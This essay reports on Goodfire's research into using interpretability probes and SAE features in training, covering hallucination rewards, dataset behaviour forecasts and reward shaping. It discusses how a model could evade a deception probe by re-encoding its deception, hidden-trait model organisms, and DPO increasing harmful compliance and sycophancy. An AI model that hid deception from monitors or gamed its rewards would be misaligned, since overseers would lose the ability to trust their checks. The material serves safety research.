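Goodfire's first detailed test of intentional design concerned hallucinations, false claims that a language model makes up and presents as fact. Checking each claim with a web search is slow and expensive, but a model's activations often contain some information about whether a claim is reliable. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this information to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model.

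The researchers first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check Gemma's long answers to factual questions using web searches. They used the results to train one probe to locate factual claims in an answer and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the system prompted Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had solved the problem.

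The researchers used the scores from these last two probes as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They multiplied each score by ratings of whether the reply was readable and on topic, so that Gemma could not get a high reward for gibberish that scored well on a probe. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

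Their main result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations, but this figure combines three effects.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections deal with the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Without the probes, the trained model keeps only the first effect. The full 58 per cent also requires the system to write 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and pick the best. Gemma without this training still cut hallucinations by roughly 30 per cent when it used the same probes and inserted corrections. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using probes while a model writes than for using them to change what it learns, although the trained model did improve.

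The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Nine of ten standard benchmark scores changed by no more than a point, and the tenth fell by two. One weakness is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers, so any consistent error it makes would affect both. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this risk.

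### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

Developers can use probes to reward a behaviour they already care about. In June 2026, Goodfire published a method that can be used before training begins to find behaviours nobody has thought of. It applies to preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The preferred answers may differ from the rejected ones in many ways besides quality, and the model can learn any of these differences.

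Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, ran both answers through a model with an SAE and recorded which features appeared in each. They grouped related features together, and also grouped answer pairs on similar topics. For each topic, they then compared how often a group of features appeared in the preferred and the rejected answers:

$$\Delta=\big(p_{\text{preferred}}-p_{\text{rejected}}\big)_{\text{in topic}}-\big(p_{\text{preferred}}-p_{\text{rejected}}\big)_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

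Suppose features for refusing a request appear in 20 per cent of the preferred answers about one topic and 50 per cent of the rejected ones, a difference of −30 percentage points. If the difference in the rest of the data is −5 points, Δ is −25 points. Subtracting the difference in the rest of the data removes general effects, such as longer preferred answers activating more features of every kind. The forecast is that training will weaken refusals, especially on that topic.

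Bhalla and colleagues tested the forecasts on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on it and measured which features became more or less common in the model's answers. The forecasts accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between groups of features. A second version, which forecast changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58 per cent. Many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

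These are good results, but the test prompts also came from Dolci, and the researchers used SAE features both to make the forecasts and to measure the outcome. The results provide less evidence about how the model would behave on unfamiliar prompts. The behavioural tests provide some of that evidence. For example, the analysis found pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request presented as fiction and the rejected answer refused. After training on Dolci, models did comply with harmful requests more often.

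The strangest finding was a cluster of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred answers contained the scene, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's summary of the research, points out that nobody would think to write a test for this. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which describes similar research, notes that earlier studies more often predicted how well a model would learn a dataset than how the dataset would change the model's behaviour.

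### Preventing the unwanted lessons

Bhalla and colleagues then tried several ways of keeping models from learning what they had found. They could remove the relevant data, steer the model during training, or use a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model attributes it to the prompt. They could also change the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

In this method, called reward shaping, *r* is the original reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, *s* measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted property, and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the preferred answer has a reward of 5 and the rejected one 4, but their scores for heavy formatting are 3 and 1. With λ at 0.5, both rewards become 3.5, so training no longer favours either answer. With λ at 1, the rewards become 2 and 3, which reverses the original preference, so training favours the plainer answer.

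The table shows how well the researchers could limit five behaviours.

| Behaviour that DPO increased | Result of trying to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Reward shaping increased refusals fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and kept much of the gain in general ability |
| Inventing web links on sensitive topics | Partial but statistically reliable reduction |
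| Praising users for nonsensical physics ideas | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Writing questionable fan fiction | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Recognising which benchmark a question came from | No statistically reliable reduction |

Predicting what the model would learn was thus easier than preventing it. Bhalla and colleagues think the last few behaviours were hard to isolate because they overlap with others that the data also reward. When they targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used less of the other kinds too. Removing the fan fiction from the preference data did not fully work either. The data from an earlier stage of fine-tuning contained a much larger cluster of fan fiction, so related examples may still have strengthened what the model had already learned.

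Goodfire's researchers also tested the methods on a fault they had planted. They rewrote a small part of the training data to mention goblins, and the model began to bring up goblins in about half of its answers. All four kinds of intervention greatly reduced this. Goodfire presents the test as proof that its method can find and fix a known fault. The test is stronger evidence that the method can fix a fault than that it can find one, because the researchers built their goblin detector from examples they had written for the purpose.

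Planted faults may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines models that researchers trained to have a hidden trait. When the researchers generated new training data for the same trait, it was consistently harder to detect with interpretability tools. A tool's success on one such model is therefore limited evidence that it will work on another.

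Goodfire's work has had little independent checking so far. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created Dolci, published an approving account in September that describes Goodfire's experiments but does not repeat them. According to the account, Goodfire could change one part of the training process and compare the result with an official model because Ai2 had released the individual answer pairs, intermediate checkpoints and training instructions. Other researchers could use these public materials to repeat the experiments.

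Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product called Silico. MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026) reported its release on 30 April. Goodfire says in *Build AI models the way you write software* that Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, and can diagnose problems such as undertraining before they affect performance. The published papers test some of the methods behind Silico but not the product itself, and no independent evaluation of it appears to have been published by late 2026.

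### When a measurement becomes a target

Many AI safety researchers object to using interpretability in training at all, because they hope to use it as an independent check, for example on whether a model that behaves well is secretly deceiving people. Suppose a probe detects deception by reading one direction in a model's activations, and training penalises a high reading. The model could avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by representing its deception along another direction. The probe would give a low reading in both cases, so researchers could no longer use it to tell them apart. Critics now call this practice "the most forbidden technique", after the title of Zvi (2025).

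McGrath accepts that training directly against a probe can teach a model to evade it, but his first reply is that small changes in method can avoid this. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could not increase its reward by rearranging its own activations, because the probes did not read them during training. It could still have learned to write text that produced misleading activations in the frozen copy, but separate grading by Gemini showed that the corrections did improve.

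Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose among 32 corrections, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model, and the success rates were essentially the same. This is direct evidence that a probe can still work after such training, but it comes from one training run and one kind of behaviour. The researchers say that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

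The safeguard experiments are less reassuring. Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering models during training on the preferred answers, but the refusal vector then had less effect on those models. Recalculating the vector from the trained model only partly restored its effect. Steering on the rejected answers instead, which created less pressure during training to counteract the steering, weakened the vector less. This supports McGrath's advice to avoid fighting gradient descent, but it also shows that a plausible method can unintentionally weaken an interpretability tool.

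His second reply is for developers to use fast tools such as SAEs during training and keep slower, more thorough ones for testing the finished model. He admits that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent information. If training moved information to where one tool couldn't detect it, related tools might miss it too.

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Goodfire's proposal to choose among the parts of a gradient rather than penalise bad thoughts. This might avoid the problem, though the post leaves the question open. A commenter replied that it would help only if researchers could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they didn't understand.

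Neel Nanda defends this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether measures of a model's internals are more fragile than measures of its behaviour. Gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution, so an intervention can work even if there is a way round it, as long as the desired behaviour is easier to learn.

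He does consider some methods riskier than others. Gradients calculated through a probe provide precise information about how to fool that probe, whereas a reward provides only a score. He worries most about repeatedly retraining the probe while the model trains, since this might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. A commenter disagreed about rewards, expecting them to teach a model to evade many probes at once, while gradients through one probe would mostly break that one. Nobody in the discussion had an experiment that settled the point.

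Nanda also questions how much there is to lose, since in February 2026 he knew of no lie detector based on a model's internals that he would trust. The critics reply that developers tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already proved it harmful. If a detector appeared to eliminate cheating during training, a company might use it without keeping a second detector to check whether the cheating was still there. This is a good reason to test such methods on small models first, but not to ban the tests.

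The critics also worried about who Goodfire would sell to. In a discussion on *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, McGrath said the leading AI companies were unlikely to be among its main customers, but he declined to rule out selling to them. He said he would support using these methods to train the most advanced models only if researchers first found a strong solution for keeping an independent check.

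### What has entered ordinary practice?

The hallucination experiment, persona vectors and predictive data debugging don't use LCA or POLCA. The hallucination probes learn from labelled claims, persona vectors come from differences in activations, and the dataset forecasts come from counting features. None of these methods requires measuring which parameters lowered the loss. The scores in the pirate example are the most similar to LCA and POLCA, but McGrath used them to illustrate an idea rather than to train a model.

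Data attribution is closer to what Goodfire does, because developers who find a fault want to know which examples caused it. But Goodfire's method, published in April 2026, relies on probes. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* explains that the method compares activations, which avoids calculating how each example changed the loss, a step that takes a lot of computation.

Engineers routinely use some other findings from the study of training, such as scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer. Both are rules about a whole network, and engineers can apply them without understanding what any part of it does. LCA's best practical result, a lower loss after freezing the last layer of a small ResNet, has not become a general rule like these.

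Losses may also help developers choose training data. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) selects pretraining data using the finding that, on some texts, the losses of different models closely track how well those models do on related benchmarks. The method needs only each model's total loss on a text, not how that loss divides among parameters.

In early 2026, using a model's internals during training was still mostly confined to research. Nanda said he would be surprised to see it in leading companies' software soon, because it would be so awkward to add. Another participant in the discussion estimated that the change would take him a few days at most. Nanda conceded that using a probe as a reward would be easier than he had first suggested, but he still expected companies to bother only if the gains were large.
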